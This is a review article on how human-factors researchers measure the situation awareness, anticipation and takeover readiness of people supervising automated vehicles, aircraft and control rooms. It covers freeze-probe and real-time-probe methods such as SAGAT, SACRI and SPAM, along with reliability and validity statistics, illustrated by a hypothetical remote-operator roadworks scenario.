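# Measuring situation awareness, anticipation and readiness to intervene in people who supervise AI-enabled systems

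## What the measures are meant to capture

Situation awareness, or "knowing what is going on", is what an operator perceives of the current situation, understands of it and projects about its near future. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept to aviation writing of about forty years ago, and much of the early research dealt with fighter pilots. Researchers now study it in people who supervise automated cars, drones, control rooms and AI software. These supervisors may have little to do for most of a shift, but they are expected to notice when the system goes wrong and step in. It is hard to tell from the outside whether they could, because a supervisor who is following everything looks much the same as one who is daydreaming until something fails.

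Researchers have built instruments to assess operators' situation awareness, anticipation and readiness before they need to intervene. Anticipation means correctly expecting what the surroundings and the automated system will do next. Readiness to intervene is the likelihood that an operator, in their current state, would successfully take over or stop the system in the time a given scenario allows.

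### From controlling to supervising

A driver who steers by hand has to look at the road and feels the vehicle respond to every movement of the wheel. When software steers, the driver no longer needs to look to keep the vehicle on the road, and the wheel no longer gives feedback on the driver's actions. The driver is no longer part of the cycle of perceiving, deciding, acting and seeing the effect. Human-factors researchers call the consequence the out-of-the-loop problem, in which operators of automated systems are less able to take over when the automation fails than they would have been if they had done the work themselves.

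Mica Endsley, the engineer whose model of situation awareness dominates this field, and Esin Kiris studied the problem experimentally in 1995. They named two likely causes, a loss of manual skill and a loss of situation awareness, and described three ways situation awareness could be lost: people watch less carefully and grow complacent, they receive different feedback from the system, and they shift from processing information actively to taking it in passively. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that recommends decisions). After the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Operators who had kept more control lost less awareness, and Endsley and Kiris judged the shift to passive processing the most probable cause. Their explanation is a judgement based on one task, so it deserves less weight than the finding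 that decisions slowed.

Automation can weaken an operator's understanding of a situation, and an observer may not notice, since the operator may well be looking at the right screen. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), a guide for people who test military systems, describes a study in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none.

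Being out of the loop is also a matter of degree. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) class supervising and monitoring an automated system as forms of out-of-the-loop performance in themselves, so the condition comes with the role and is not a particular failing of the operator. One remedy is to automate less, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores divisions of labour between fully manual and fully automatic as a way to keep the operator involved.

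*Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation* (Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver must keep watch. In these cars, drivers' gaze spreads away from the road ahead, and their eye-hand coordination can deteriorate because their hands have nothing to do. Some drivers get bored and sleepy, while others take up a second task and become overloaded. Both groups are less ready to take the wheel, but a measure of workload (how much of a person's mental capacity a task uses) would put them at opposite ends of its scale.

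### A running example: vehicle 3 and the roadworks

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the instruments. A remote operator watches four automated delivery vehicles from a desk, using a camera feed from each and a map of their planned paths. Workers have closed a lane with cones and a barrier but left the old lane markings on the road. Vehicle 3 follows the markings and gives no warning because its software has detected no problem, which is called a silent failure. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

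| Time | Ground truth (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The roadworks sign and the first cones come into view in vehicle 3's camera picture, 70 m before the barrier. This is the first visible sign of trouble. |
| 2 s | Vehicle 1 stops behind a parked van and asks the operator for help. |
| 4 s | Vehicle 3 plans its path along the old markings into the closed lane. The path appears on the operator's map. |
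| 12 s | Last moment to act. Vehicle 3 is 10 m from the barrier. |
| 14 s | If nobody has intervened, vehicle 3 hits the barrier. |

Vehicle 3 travels at 5 metres per second. It covers 5 metres in the one second a stop command takes to arrive, and another 5 while braking. The last moment to send the command is therefore at 12 seconds. The first sign came at 0 seconds, so the time budget is 12 seconds. If the vehicle had detected its own difficulty at 6 seconds and sent a takeover request then, the budget counted from that request would have been 6 seconds.

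The table is the ground truth, the independent record against which a tester scores an answer or a reaction. A simulator produces this record automatically. On a real street, someone has to reconstruct it from logs and video, which isn't possible for some events.

### The three levels of situation awareness

Endsley gave her formal definition of situation awareness in 1988 and set out the full model in 1995. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) explains the model's three levels with examples from the cockpit. At Level 1, perception, the pilot picks up the relevant elements, such as other aircraft, mountains or a warning light, along with their state and movement. At Level 2, comprehension, the pilot combines those elements and understands what they mean for the goal at hand, for instance that enemy aircraft in a certain pattern have a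 certain purpose. At Level 3, projection, the pilot can predict what the elements will do in the near future, such as how those aircraft are likely to attack.

At the delivery desk, an operator with level 1 awareness has seen the cones in vehicle 3's picture and knows the vehicle's speed. An operator with level 2 awareness has connected the cones with the path on the map and understands that the vehicle is heading into a closed lane. An operator with level 3 awareness knows that the vehicle will reach the barrier within seconds unless somebody stops it. The operator needs level 3 awareness to know that vehicle 3 is more urgent than vehicle 1 and its parked van.

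Awareness in this model is always relative to a task. Green and colleagues stress that it means knowing what is critical to the operator's decisions, not knowing everything about the situation. An operator gains nothing by recalling the colour of a parked van if no decision depends on it. Test writers therefore have to work out first what the job requires people to know, which accounts for a good part of the effort the better instruments require.

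The levels build on each other, but people can be good at one and poor at the next. Endsley and Jones point out that a novice may perceive the same elements as an expert and still be far worse at combining them. Novices have to combine them within the limits of attention and working memory. Experts get around those limits with mental models, stored knowledge of how a kind of situation works, which guide them to what matters and fill in missing information. This knowledge can also mislead them. Green and colleagues mention air traffic controllers who overlook a mismatch between an aircraft's type and the type on its flight strip because they see what they expect to see. An operator who has watched vehicle 3 pass a hundred sets of cones without trouble runs the same risk at the next set.

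Failures of perception, the lowest level of the model, are common enough to matter. Endsley and Jones cite a review of American investigations into airliner accidents in which lapses of attention while taking in information accounted for 31% of the accidents involving pilot error. Researchers still use the division into perception, comprehension and projection. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, defines situation awareness in those terms. Researchers disagree about whether the three form a single construct that one score can represent.

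### Knowing, expecting and being able to act

Projection covers the elements of the situation as the operator understands it. Anticipation includes projection and also covers how the automated system tends to behave. An operator who knows that these vehicles rely on painted lines can expect trouble from a notice that roadworks begin today, before the first cone appears. Without that knowledge, an operator may watch the picture closely and still expect the vehicle to steer round the cones, as it always has.

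Gonçalves and colleagues describe a study by Victor in which a hidden human operator made a car appear automated to the people sitting in it. When the system malfunctioned, drivers who had their eyes on the road were unable to avoid the crash. Victor's explanation was that they misunderstood what the system could do and so did not expect it to fail. A record of where they were looking would not have shown a problem.

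Readiness to intervene differs from the other measures because it is a probability of success, which depends on the scenario as much as on the person. Gonçalves and colleagues take the definition from a technical report of the International Organization for Standardization. They add, from other researchers, that a ready driver gathers enough resources to meet the scenario's demands within the time budget. Readiness is therefore specific to a scenario, and the same operator may be ready for the 12-second version of the roadworks but not the 6-second one. Some models go further and treat readiness as a threshold, the minimum a person must have available for a given scenario.

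Researchers commonly divide readiness into a cognitive and a physical part. The cognitive part includes situation awareness, attention and spare mental capacity. The physical part covers alertness and whether hands and feet can reach and use the controls. Several of the studies in the review found that drivers can put their hands on the wheel some time before they manage an evasive manoeuvre, so "hands on" marks the beginning of a takeover but is little evidence of its success.

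An operator at the delivery desk can understand the situation and still be unable to intervene in time. Suppose she is steering vehicle 1 round the parked van when, at 10 seconds, she sees exactly what vehicle 3 is about to do. Her awareness is complete at all three levels, and she would answer every question about the situation correctly. But she must release vehicle 1 before the console accepts a command for another vehicle, and releasing it takes 3 seconds. Her stop command goes out at 13 seconds, one second too late.

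An aviation accident shows the opposite case. A 2000 presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew were at the controls and actively flying the approach, but they may have lost track of the autopilot's mode and entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a slope of 3.3 degrees. At an ordinary approach speed, a 3.3-degree slope is roughly 800 feet per minute, so on this account the aircraft was descending about four times as fast as the crew believed. They could have corrected the descent at any moment but did not know it needed correcting.

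The same list includes a Boeing 737 that crashed on take-off from LaGuardia in 1989, after someone accidentally disarmed the automatic throttle. The crew could not gain control because the rudder trim was wrong. By then, the state of the aircraft limited what any pilot could do, however well the crew understood their situation. A score for the person does not measure this limit, and the definition of readiness includes it only through the scenario.

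Good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it, so Green and colleagues warn testers against inferring awareness from performance alone. If the operator stops vehicle 3 in time, she may have understood the roadworks, or she may have stopped all four vehicles because the parked van flustered her.

### Two questions that sort the instruments

The dozens of existing instruments differ mainly in two ways. The first is whether the tester measures awareness directly, by asking the operator to report it, or infers it from something else. The second is whether the tester checks the result against facts or relies on somebody's judgement.

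| | Checked against facts | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured directly** | Probes, such as "Which vehicle is heading for a closed lane?"; predictions scored against what happened next | Self-ratings, such as "I knew what was going on", from 1 to 7 |
| **Inferred** | Staged failures and takeover tests (did she stop vehicle 3 before 12 s?); eye and body signals | Ratings by an observer who watches the operator work |

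Probes are questions whose answers the tester can compare with the ground truth, but someone has to write them for each job and interrupt the operator to ask them. Self-ratings are easier to use, because one form fits every job and takes a minute at the end of a shift. However, operators can rate only the awareness they think they had. An operator who never saw cones in the road, for example, has no reason to lower her rating for missing them.

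Observers can rate operators without interrupting them, and may know about the cones when the operator does not. But they see only behaviour and have to infer the awareness behind it. A tester who stages a failure to see whether the operator notices and acts can record the outcome directly, but also has to infer awareness from it, for the reasons given in the examples of the operator with the slow console and the flustered operator.

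Eye and body signals are the hardest to place in the grid. A camera can establish that the operator looked at vehicle 3's picture for 0.8 seconds, but inferring her awareness or readiness from that is a further step, which can reintroduce judgement. Gonçalves and colleagues note that some machine-learning systems for estimating driver readiness learned from video that experts had labelled "good" or "bad" by their own criteria, so the ground truth was opinion even though the input was measured.

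Researchers classify measures of situation awareness differently. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, a systematic review by Wachs, Yu and colleagues at Purdue University and Ford, classes a well-known self-rating as a direct measure and physiological signals as indirect ones. Green and colleagues hold that neither subjective nor objective measures are inherently better, because they capture different information. For a system meant to improve awareness, however, they want objective measures and a comparison with the older system, and they caution against relying on surveys wherever awareness is critical. Most of the measures used in the military testing they know are surveys.

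### Reliability, validity and sensitivity

A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when the same person or event is measured again under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it claims to capture. A reliable measure can still be invalid. In *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the United States Air Force, Fracker (1991) gives the example of the length of pilots' noses, which can be measured very consistently but is worthless as an index of their skill in combat. However, a measure that gives a different answer every time cannot be valid, so reliability limits how valid a measure can be.

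The standard theory makes this exact. Any observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error e:

X = T + e

If T and e are uncorrelated, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

In an invented example, true differences between operators contribute a variance of 6 and error contributes 4, so reliability is 6/10, or 0.60. Averaging each operator's results from two equally good sets of questions halves the error variance to 2 and leaves the true variance at 6, so reliability rises to 6/8, or 0.75. This is why Fracker recommends more observations as the easiest way to fix an unreliable measure, provided that the observations correlate with each other.

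He also warns about using the scores as a profile, for instance to learn whether an operator is weaker at perception or at projection. Such a comparison depends on the difference between two scores. If the scores correlate, subtracting one from the other removes much of the true score they share but leaves the error. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.60, their difference has a reliability of only 0.50. A test can therefore rank operators tolerably well overall and still be poor at identifying what each needs to practise.

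The reliability of situation awareness measures is hard to check. The standard method is to test the same people twice and correlate the results, which assumes that nothing has changed in between and that the first test has not affected the second. Neither assumption holds, because awareness changes from second to second and an operator who was asked about cones in the first test will look for cones in the second.

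Validity comes in several forms. Content validity concerns coverage: a set of questions that deals only with vehicle positions leaves out most of what the delivery operator needs to know. Criterion validity concerns the match with an outcome that matters, such as whether people with high scores in fact stop vehicle 3. Construct validity is the hardest to establish, since it concerns whether the score reflects the unobservable thing the theory describes. Fracker proposes three checks for it:

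- The measure should pick up what operators knew at the moment and keep it apart from what they can work out afterwards. Given ten quiet minutes, almost anyone could deduce that vehicle 3 had followed the old markings.
- Scores should fall when operators have to spread their attention over a larger or more complex situation, say eight vehicles in place of four.
- When the task gets harder, either awareness should fall or mental effort should rise, or both. If neither moves, something is wrong with the measurement.

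Fracker concedes that when a measure fails a check, either the measure or the theory behind it may be at fault. According to Green and colleagues, testers usually validate a new measure by comparing it with operators' performance or with established question-based measures. But performance depends on much besides awareness, so a weak correlation with it may be due to a poor measure or to those other influences.

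Sensitivity is how reliably a measure shows a difference in awareness where one is expected. Green and colleagues cite an early example from Endsley, who compared old and new cockpit electronics. An objective test of awareness showed that pilots were better at finding enemy aircraft with the new set. A measure will miss such a difference if its questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, even if each question is sound. A measure can also pick up a difference in something other than awareness. For example, scores on a rating that actually tracks workload will shift when an operator goes from four vehicles to eight, as scores on a good awareness test should, so the tester won't know whether the difference is in awareness or workload.

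Among existing instruments, probes meet these standards best, according to the survey by Green and colleagues. They cite meta-analyses indicating that two widely researched techniques, one that pauses the simulation to ask questions and one that asks them while it runs, are both reliable and predict performance about equally well. Few studies address the validity of self-ratings based on the three levels, and researchers have published relatively little on ratings by observers. There are hardly any established measures for inferring awareness from behaviour, so testers who want to do this must validate their own measure or accept the risk that it does not work. Where evidence is this thin, users can seldom tell how much of a score is error, although this does not show that the tool is bad.

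As early as 1991, Fracker listed reliability and content validity as serious unsolved problems in measuring situation awareness. Measures of readiness to intervene are even weaker. Gonçalves and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure it and no way to observe it directly, and most of the studies they reviewed used either drivers' own ratings or expert observers' judgments as the ground truth.

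## Questions asked while the simulation is frozen

Endsley, whose three-level model the instruments mostly follow, also invented the best-known instrument, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator what was going on at that instant. The tester then compares the answers with the simulator's record. Such questions are called freeze probes, or queries in SAGAT. Endsley described the procedure in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), the proceedings of a conference on these measures.

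### Finding out what operators need to know

The preparation starts with a goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced operators about what they are trying to achieve, breaks each goal into smaller goals, lists the decisions each one involves, and asks what a person must know to make those decisions well. The analyst asks about goals because a list of what the present screens show would only reproduce their designers' choices.

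At the delivery desk, one goal is to keep the vehicles from hitting anything. One subgoal is to keep them out of closed lanes, and one of the decisions is which vehicle to deal with first. To decide that, the operator needs to know where each vehicle is and how fast it is going (level 1), whether its planned path is passable (level 2), and how soon it will be in trouble if nobody acts (level 3). A full analysis of even this small job would produce dozens of such items.

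The analysis is also the basis for the claim that SAGAT has content validity, meaning that its questions cover what the job requires. This has to be shown again for every new set of questions. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* (Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2023) assessed 15 instruments against a formal standard for the quality of measures. A 39-item version of SAGAT for nurse anaesthetists was the only one with high-quality evidence that its questions were relevant. There was only low-quality evidence that those questions covered everything important, and very low-quality evidence that people understood them. Other health-care versions in the review had 31 or seven items, so two studies that both report "SAGAT scores" may have very little in common.

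### Three queries for the roadworks

Suppose the tester freezes the roadworks scenario at 8 seconds. By then, vehicle 3 has covered 40 of the 70 metres to the barrier, and its path into the closed lane has been on the map for 4 seconds.

| Level | Query | Correct answer at 8 s (illustrative) | Accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | How fast is each vehicle travelling? | Vehicle 3: 5 m/s | Within 1 m/s |
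| 2, comprehension | Which vehicles, if any, are on a path they cannot complete? | Vehicle 3 | Vehicle 3 and no other moving vehicle |
| 3, projection | If nobody intervenes, which moving vehicle will hit something first, and when? If none will, answer "none". | Vehicle 3, in 6 seconds | Vehicle 3, within 2 seconds |

None of the queries names vehicle 3 as the one in trouble, and all of them make sense when nothing is wrong. The simulator can supply the first answer from its log and the third by running the scenario forward. The second may need a rule for deciding when a vehicle cannot complete its path. Where the computer has no such rule, Endsley lets an experienced observer who can see all the information decide the correct answer, so the ground truth for the higher levels of situation awareness can contain some opinion. The third query tests prediction only briefly, and testers who care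 mainly about what operators expect use longer tests designed to measure it.

The answer format also affects scores. In one of the nursing versions, the level 1 items were yes-or-no questions and the level 3 items offered two possible answers, so a student who guessed on all of them would get about half right.

### Running the freeze

Operators practise the procedure before the real trials. Endsley found that three to five practice freezes were usually enough for them to become comfortable with it. She tells them to attend to their work as they normally would and to treat the queries as secondary.

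Freezes should come at random times, because operators will prepare for them if they always come at the same point or with the same kind of event. One informal rule is to have no freeze in the first three to five minutes, so that operators can build up a picture of the situation, and no two freezes within a minute of each other. During a freeze, the displays go blank and nobody may talk. If several people share the simulation, they all answer at the same time.

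Operators rarely have time to answer every question, so the computer selects some at random at each stop. Operators should attempt even the questions that seem unimportant, because they may be unaware of what makes them important. A tester interested in closed lanes, for example, can include a question about them at every stop, but must mix it with a random sample of the others. Otherwise operators learn what is being tested and shift their attention to it from other areas, which looks like an improvement in awareness. After a fixed time, up to about two minutes, the simulation resumes whether or not the operator has finished.

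Randomly timed freezes are likely to miss a short event. In a 30-minute session with no freeze in the first three minutes, a single random freeze has less than a 1% chance of landing in the 12 seconds when the operator could still save vehicle 3. Five freezes would raise the chance to about 4%. A tester who wants to ask about the roadworks in particular has to schedule a freeze there and include enough others that operators don't learn to associate freezes with trouble.

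### Scoring, and how little one score says

The tester marks an answer right if it falls within the accepted band and wrong if it doesn't. Endsley encourages guessing because experienced people also act on informed guesses at work. She counts an unanswered query as wrong. A lucky guess therefore scores the same as knowledge, unless the tester also asks how sure the operator was.

She then tabulates the share of correct answers for each query separately, because a single total can hide differences that matter to the tester. Suppose operators answer 90% of the speed queries and 50% of the path queries correctly with an old display, and 50% and 90% with a new one. If the two kinds of query are equally numerous, the total is 70% for both displays, even though the new one is better for avoiding the barrier. When there are too few answers to analyse each query, grouping them by level keeps at least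 some of this information.

An individual's score is imprecise. If an operator answers 21 of 30 queries correctly, the score p is 0.70, and the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/30) = 0.70 ± 0.16

or about 54% to 86%. A colleague with 25 correct answers, or 83%, may well be no better.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 30 answers were independent. Ten of them may come from one freeze, and if the operator was absorbed in vehicle 1 at that moment, she will miss several queries about the other vehicles. With three freezes of ten queries and a modest correlation of 0.10 between answers from the same freeze, the 30 answers provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. The interval then runs from about 47% to 93%.

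Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers to each query for each design were adequate in studies where the same people tried every design. If each freeze uses half of the queries, collecting 30 answers to each takes about 60 freezes per design, or five freezes for each of a dozen operators. That is feasible for comparing two displays, but to learn as much about one operator, a tester would have to freeze that person's work about 60 times.

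### A version for control rooms

A nuclear control room shows many readings that drift slowly, and their direction matters more than their exact values. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø of Norway's Institutt for energiteknikk therefore designed their Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), described in Garland and Endsley's proceedings, to ask about trends. It covers 35 plant measurements and asks three questions about each: how it has developed in the recent past, how it now compares with its normal state, and how it will develop over the next few minutes. The resulting 105 questions have fixed answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease". At each freeze, the operators turn away from the displays and answer 12 questions that a computer selects. One scenario had 13 freezes.

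Collier and Follesø score the answers as a detection task. Reporting a real drift is a hit, and reporting a drift that did not happen is a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F they calculate an index called A′. In its standard form, when H is at least as large as F,

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

An A′ of 0.5 means that the operator cannot tell drifting readings from steady ones, and 1 means that the operator can tell them apart perfectly. An invented example, in which three-quarters of the readings are drifting, shows the advantage of A′ over percentage correct. One operator reports a drift 90% of the time, whether or not the reading is drifting. Another reports 70% of the real drifts and raises false alarms on 30% of the steady readings. Both are right 70% of the time, but A′ is 0.50 for the first and 0.79 for the second.

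The early results were encouraging but came from a handful of people. A licensed crew scored better than research staff, scores fell just after a disturbance began, and the ranking of six staff members matched the researchers' predictions based on their knowledge of the plant. Scores for past, present and future did not correlate significantly with each other. Collier and Follesø took this to mean that SACRI measures separate components of awareness. With so few data, unreliable scores could equally explain the lack of correlation.

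In a test of the alarm display, the researchers stopped a text list of alarms from updating for part of each scenario and left a graphical overview running. For the three more knowledgeable participants, average A′ was 0.81 when the list was not updating and 0.62 when it was. Collier and Follesø suggested that a live list and a live overview together were too much to take in. They concluded that SACRI could be sensitive to changes in a display. But they had not expected awareness to be better when the list was not updating, and the difference could have arisen by chance.

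### How often SAGAT finds the expected difference

The largest body of evidence on this point is Endsley's own. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021) examined 243 studies to compare SAGAT with a technique based on real-time probes. SAGAT showed the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used it as intended and, by subtraction, about 80% among the other 88.

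These rates are high, and the results come from many laboratories and several kinds of work. However, Endsley invented the technique, and deciding which studies used it "as intended" takes judgement. A reviewer who already knows the studies' results may unintentionally look harder for procedural faults in those where the technique failed.

Counting successes has other weaknesses, whoever does the counting. Studies that find no difference are harder to publish, and nobody knows how many such studies of SAGAT remain unpublished. If there were 40, the success rate would fall from 85.5% to 68%. The count also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, so a tester cannot use it to decide how big a study to plan.

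Analysing each query separately also raises the risk of a false positive. If a study tests ten unrelated queries at the usual 5% threshold and there is no real effect, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference. Such a difference is weak evidence if the researchers did not say in advance which query should change. In the SACRI alarm study, a difference appeared where nobody had predicted one.

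*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, found more extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any of the other 37 tools it identified. It suggests SAGAT as current best practice, with reservations about how practical it is. This is similar to Endsley's assessment, but the agreement is only partly independent because the evidence includes Endsley's reviews. In health care, however, Ghaderi and colleagues could not recommend any instrument as the most suitable and classed all 15, including SAGAT, as promising but in need of further testing.

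There is less evidence on reliability. Endsley cites a study with Bolstad in which scores were highly consistent across two sets of simulation trials, but only four people took part. Other researchers use Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly answers to different questions correlate. One nursing study reported values from .373 to .723. Researchers often want at least .70, and a value of .373, taken at face value, would mean that error accounts for well over half of the variation in scores.

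Alpha is a harsh test for SAGAT, though, because it is meant for questions that all measure the same thing, and SAGAT's questions deliberately cover everything the job involves. An operator who is busy with vehicle 1 will know a lot about it and little about vehicle 3, so her scores on the two will differ even if they accurately reflect what she knows. A low alpha is still a good reason not to add up the answers and treat the total as a property of the person.

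### Does a freeze test memory, or change behaviour?

Critics have long objected that a person facing a blank screen has to answer from memory. Endsley replies that the questions come immediately after the freeze, while the information is fresh. In her experiments, people could answer for five or six minutes after the freeze without signs that their memory was fading.

This answers the worry that operators forget things during the freeze, but not the objection that they may never have memorised information that was always on display. A supervisor who knows where to find a vehicle's speed, and looks whenever she needs it, may be well in control and still fail the speed query. Stephen Small of Harvard Medical School encountered a similar problem when he tried SAGAT with anaesthetists in a simulator. In his chapter for Garland and Endsley, he suspected that random queries made skilled people's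 understanding look more incomplete than it was, because they could not quickly recall facts irrelevant to what they were doing.

The other long-standing criticism is that freezes disturb the work. Endsley tested whether a freeze, or even the expectation of one, affected performance. Six experienced former fighter pilots each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In the rest, they were told there might be one, and half of those missions were frozen for two minutes. The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. The pilots themselves were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they said afterwards that they had ignored the warning.

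With six pilots, the study was likely to detect only a fairly large effect. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as independent, although each pilot contributed 15. Similar results make this one more convincing. In a 2021 review, Endsley counted 11 studies in which freezes did not harm performance. As a precaution, she had already recommended running half of the trials without freezes when testers also want to measure performance.

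However, people's behaviour can change even when their performance does not. Small's trainees soon learned to glance at the monitors when the person with the questions walked into the room. The waveforms vanished at once, but the numerical readings stayed up just long enough to read. Glancing at the monitors need not have harmed their treatment of the simulated patient, but their answers would have overstated how aware they had been a moment earlier. A computer that blanks every display at the same instant prevents this problem.

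Small also tried letting the rest of the surgical team carry on during the questions, but the trainees complained that they were worrying about what they might be missing. The same problem makes SAGAT hard to use outside a simulator, where traffic does not stop for the questions. Endsley thought a tester might question one pilot in flight while another flew the aircraft, but only with extreme caution.

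### Two experiments with automation

An experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) shows why it is useful to score each level of situation awareness separately. Participants chose routes in a navigation task under five conditions. In the first, they worked without help. In the other four, an expert system made suggestions, acted once the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or decided and acted by itself.

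In Endsley and Kiris's study, participants under full automation did as well as the others on questions about the basic facts (level 1) but worse on questions about what those facts meant (level 2). If Endsley and Kiris had reported only a total score, good answers on level 1 would have partly hidden the worse performance on level 2.

Drivers who have been reading or dozing when the car hands back control have to build up awareness from nothing. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, studied how long this takes, using video clips instead of a frozen simulator. In the first study, 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip they rebuilt the scene by placing cars on a screen and indicating whether each was faster or slower than their own. Lu compared their reconstructions with the real positions and speeds. People judged the number of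 cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

The second study added a hazard to some of the clips, in which a car ahead slowed to a standstill in the participant's own lane. The 32 participants first decided what to do (nothing, brake, or swerve left or right) and then rebuilt the scene. The hazard made little difference to the reconstructions, except in the 1-second clips, where it kept people from checking the rear-view mirror. People chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous scenes after 9 seconds of viewing, which is within the range where knowledge of the number of cars had levelled off in the first study.

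Lu's results therefore cast doubt on any plan that gives a driver a few seconds to take over. In some studies he reviews, takeover times were as short as one second, which is too little time to work out what is around the car. His figures do not transfer directly to a real car, though, because the participants sat at a monitor, knew that a test would follow every clip, and had nothing else to do. A driver who has to put down a phone first would probably need longer, while one who has glanced up now and then already knows something about the surrounding traffic and may need less time.

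In the early 1990s, researchers showed people videotapes of a nuclear control room and paused them to ask questions. Endsley cautioned that people who watch passively may have different awareness from people who do the work. Supervisors of automation mostly watch, so a clip resembles their job more closely than it resembles a fighter pilot's.

### Queries about work that the system does

Automation makes it harder to decide what an operator ought to know. When software controls the speed of four vehicles, an operator may sensibly stop tracking speed so that she can concentrate on the roads ahead. Both she and an operator who has stopped paying attention to the task will then fail a query about speed, and their scores won't show which of them has a problem.

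Dropping the speed query does not solve this, because speed matters again when the software fails. It then determines whether a stop command will reach vehicle 3 in time. A task analysis for a supervisor therefore has to cover both watching the system while it works and stepping in when it doesn't. It should also include facts about the system itself, such as its mode and what it relies on to find its lane. An analysis from when people drove the vehicles themselves would lack these facts and include many details that operators no longer need to remember. For details that operators only need to be able to find, a question asked with the displays visible is a fairer test.

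Freezing the simulation also makes a supervisor's alertness harder to measure. Supervisors often struggle because nothing has happened for an hour, and a freeze breaks that monotony. It wakes a drowsy operator, who can infer that the tester is interested in this part of the shift. The queries add to the effect, since an operator who has just been asked which vehicles are on a path they cannot complete will check the paths as soon as the map returns.

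In the roadworks scenario, the freeze at 8 seconds leaves 4 seconds to send the stop command. If the tester resumes the run after two minutes of questions, the operator has had that time to think about what she saw, and she may well stop vehicle 3 as soon as the picture returns. That would be poor evidence that she would have noticed the silent failure during ordinary work. To test that, the tester needs a separate run with no freeze before the roadworks.

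## Questions asked while the work continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the displays on and lets the work continue while the tester asks questions, which is one way to address the objection that freezing the task tests memory. The operator may look up the answer, and the tester measures how long she takes. Francis Durso and other researchers at the University of Oklahoma developed the method in the 1990s, and it is now the most popular form of real-time probe.

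Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers*, give the example of an aircraft's call sign. A controller does not need to remember it, but has to know where to find it when speaking to the pilot. An operator who has lost track of the situation has to search for it, which takes longer. Response time can therefore reveal a difference in awareness between two people who both answer correctly.

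### Two delays in one exchange

The tester first signals that a question is waiting. The operator accepts it when she can, hears it and answers. As Salmon, Stanton and colleagues explain in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, researchers treat the delay before accepting as an indicator of workload and the delay before a correct answer as an indicator of awareness. At the delivery desk, an exchange might go like this:

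| Time | Event (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 5.0 s | A tone tells the operator that a question is waiting. She is busy with vehicle 1. |
| 7.0 s | She presses a key to accept. |
| 9.5 s | The tester finishes asking, "Which vehicles, if any, are on a path they cannot complete?" |
| 11.0 s | She answers, "Vehicle 3." |

She took 2.0 seconds to accept and 1.5 seconds to answer. Suppose a colleague accepts at the same moment but has not noticed the path into the closed lane. He searches the map and gives the same answer at 13.5 seconds, a delay of 4.0 seconds. Both answers are correct, but his comes after the last moment to stop the vehicle, at 12 seconds.

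As with a freeze, the question itself prompted both of them to check the paths. SPAM measures how quickly a supervisor can find a fact when asked, but not whether she would think to look for it on her own, which she must do to catch a silent failure.

The correct answer can change before the operator accepts the question. If the operator accepts at 15 seconds, vehicle 3 has already hit the barrier. The tester therefore needs to record when each question was asked and answered, and score the answer against the situation at that time.

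Durso and colleagues tried the method with 12 air traffic control instructors who had an average of 19 years in the field. The questions came over a telephone line that the controllers also used for other calls in the simulation. Some were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and others were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. The controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another 4 seconds to answer. They answered more questions correctly than in a separate session with freeze probes, as would be expected when the information stays on the screen.

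Each controller got six SPAM questions in a 30-minute scenario. Every question had two possible answers, so lucky guesses counted towards the average time for correct answers. With so few questions, one long search or quick guess can change a controller's average considerably.

### What the delays measure

One experiment casts doubt on the usual reading of the two delays, in which workload affects the time people take to pick up the phone rather than the time they take to answer the questions. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), 50 psychology students with no experience of air traffic control ran a simulated sector. Every two minutes, they rated their workload and the experimenter phoned them with three yes-or-no questions. The workload ratings correlated significantly with the time the students took to answer the questions, but not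 with the time they took to pick up the phone.

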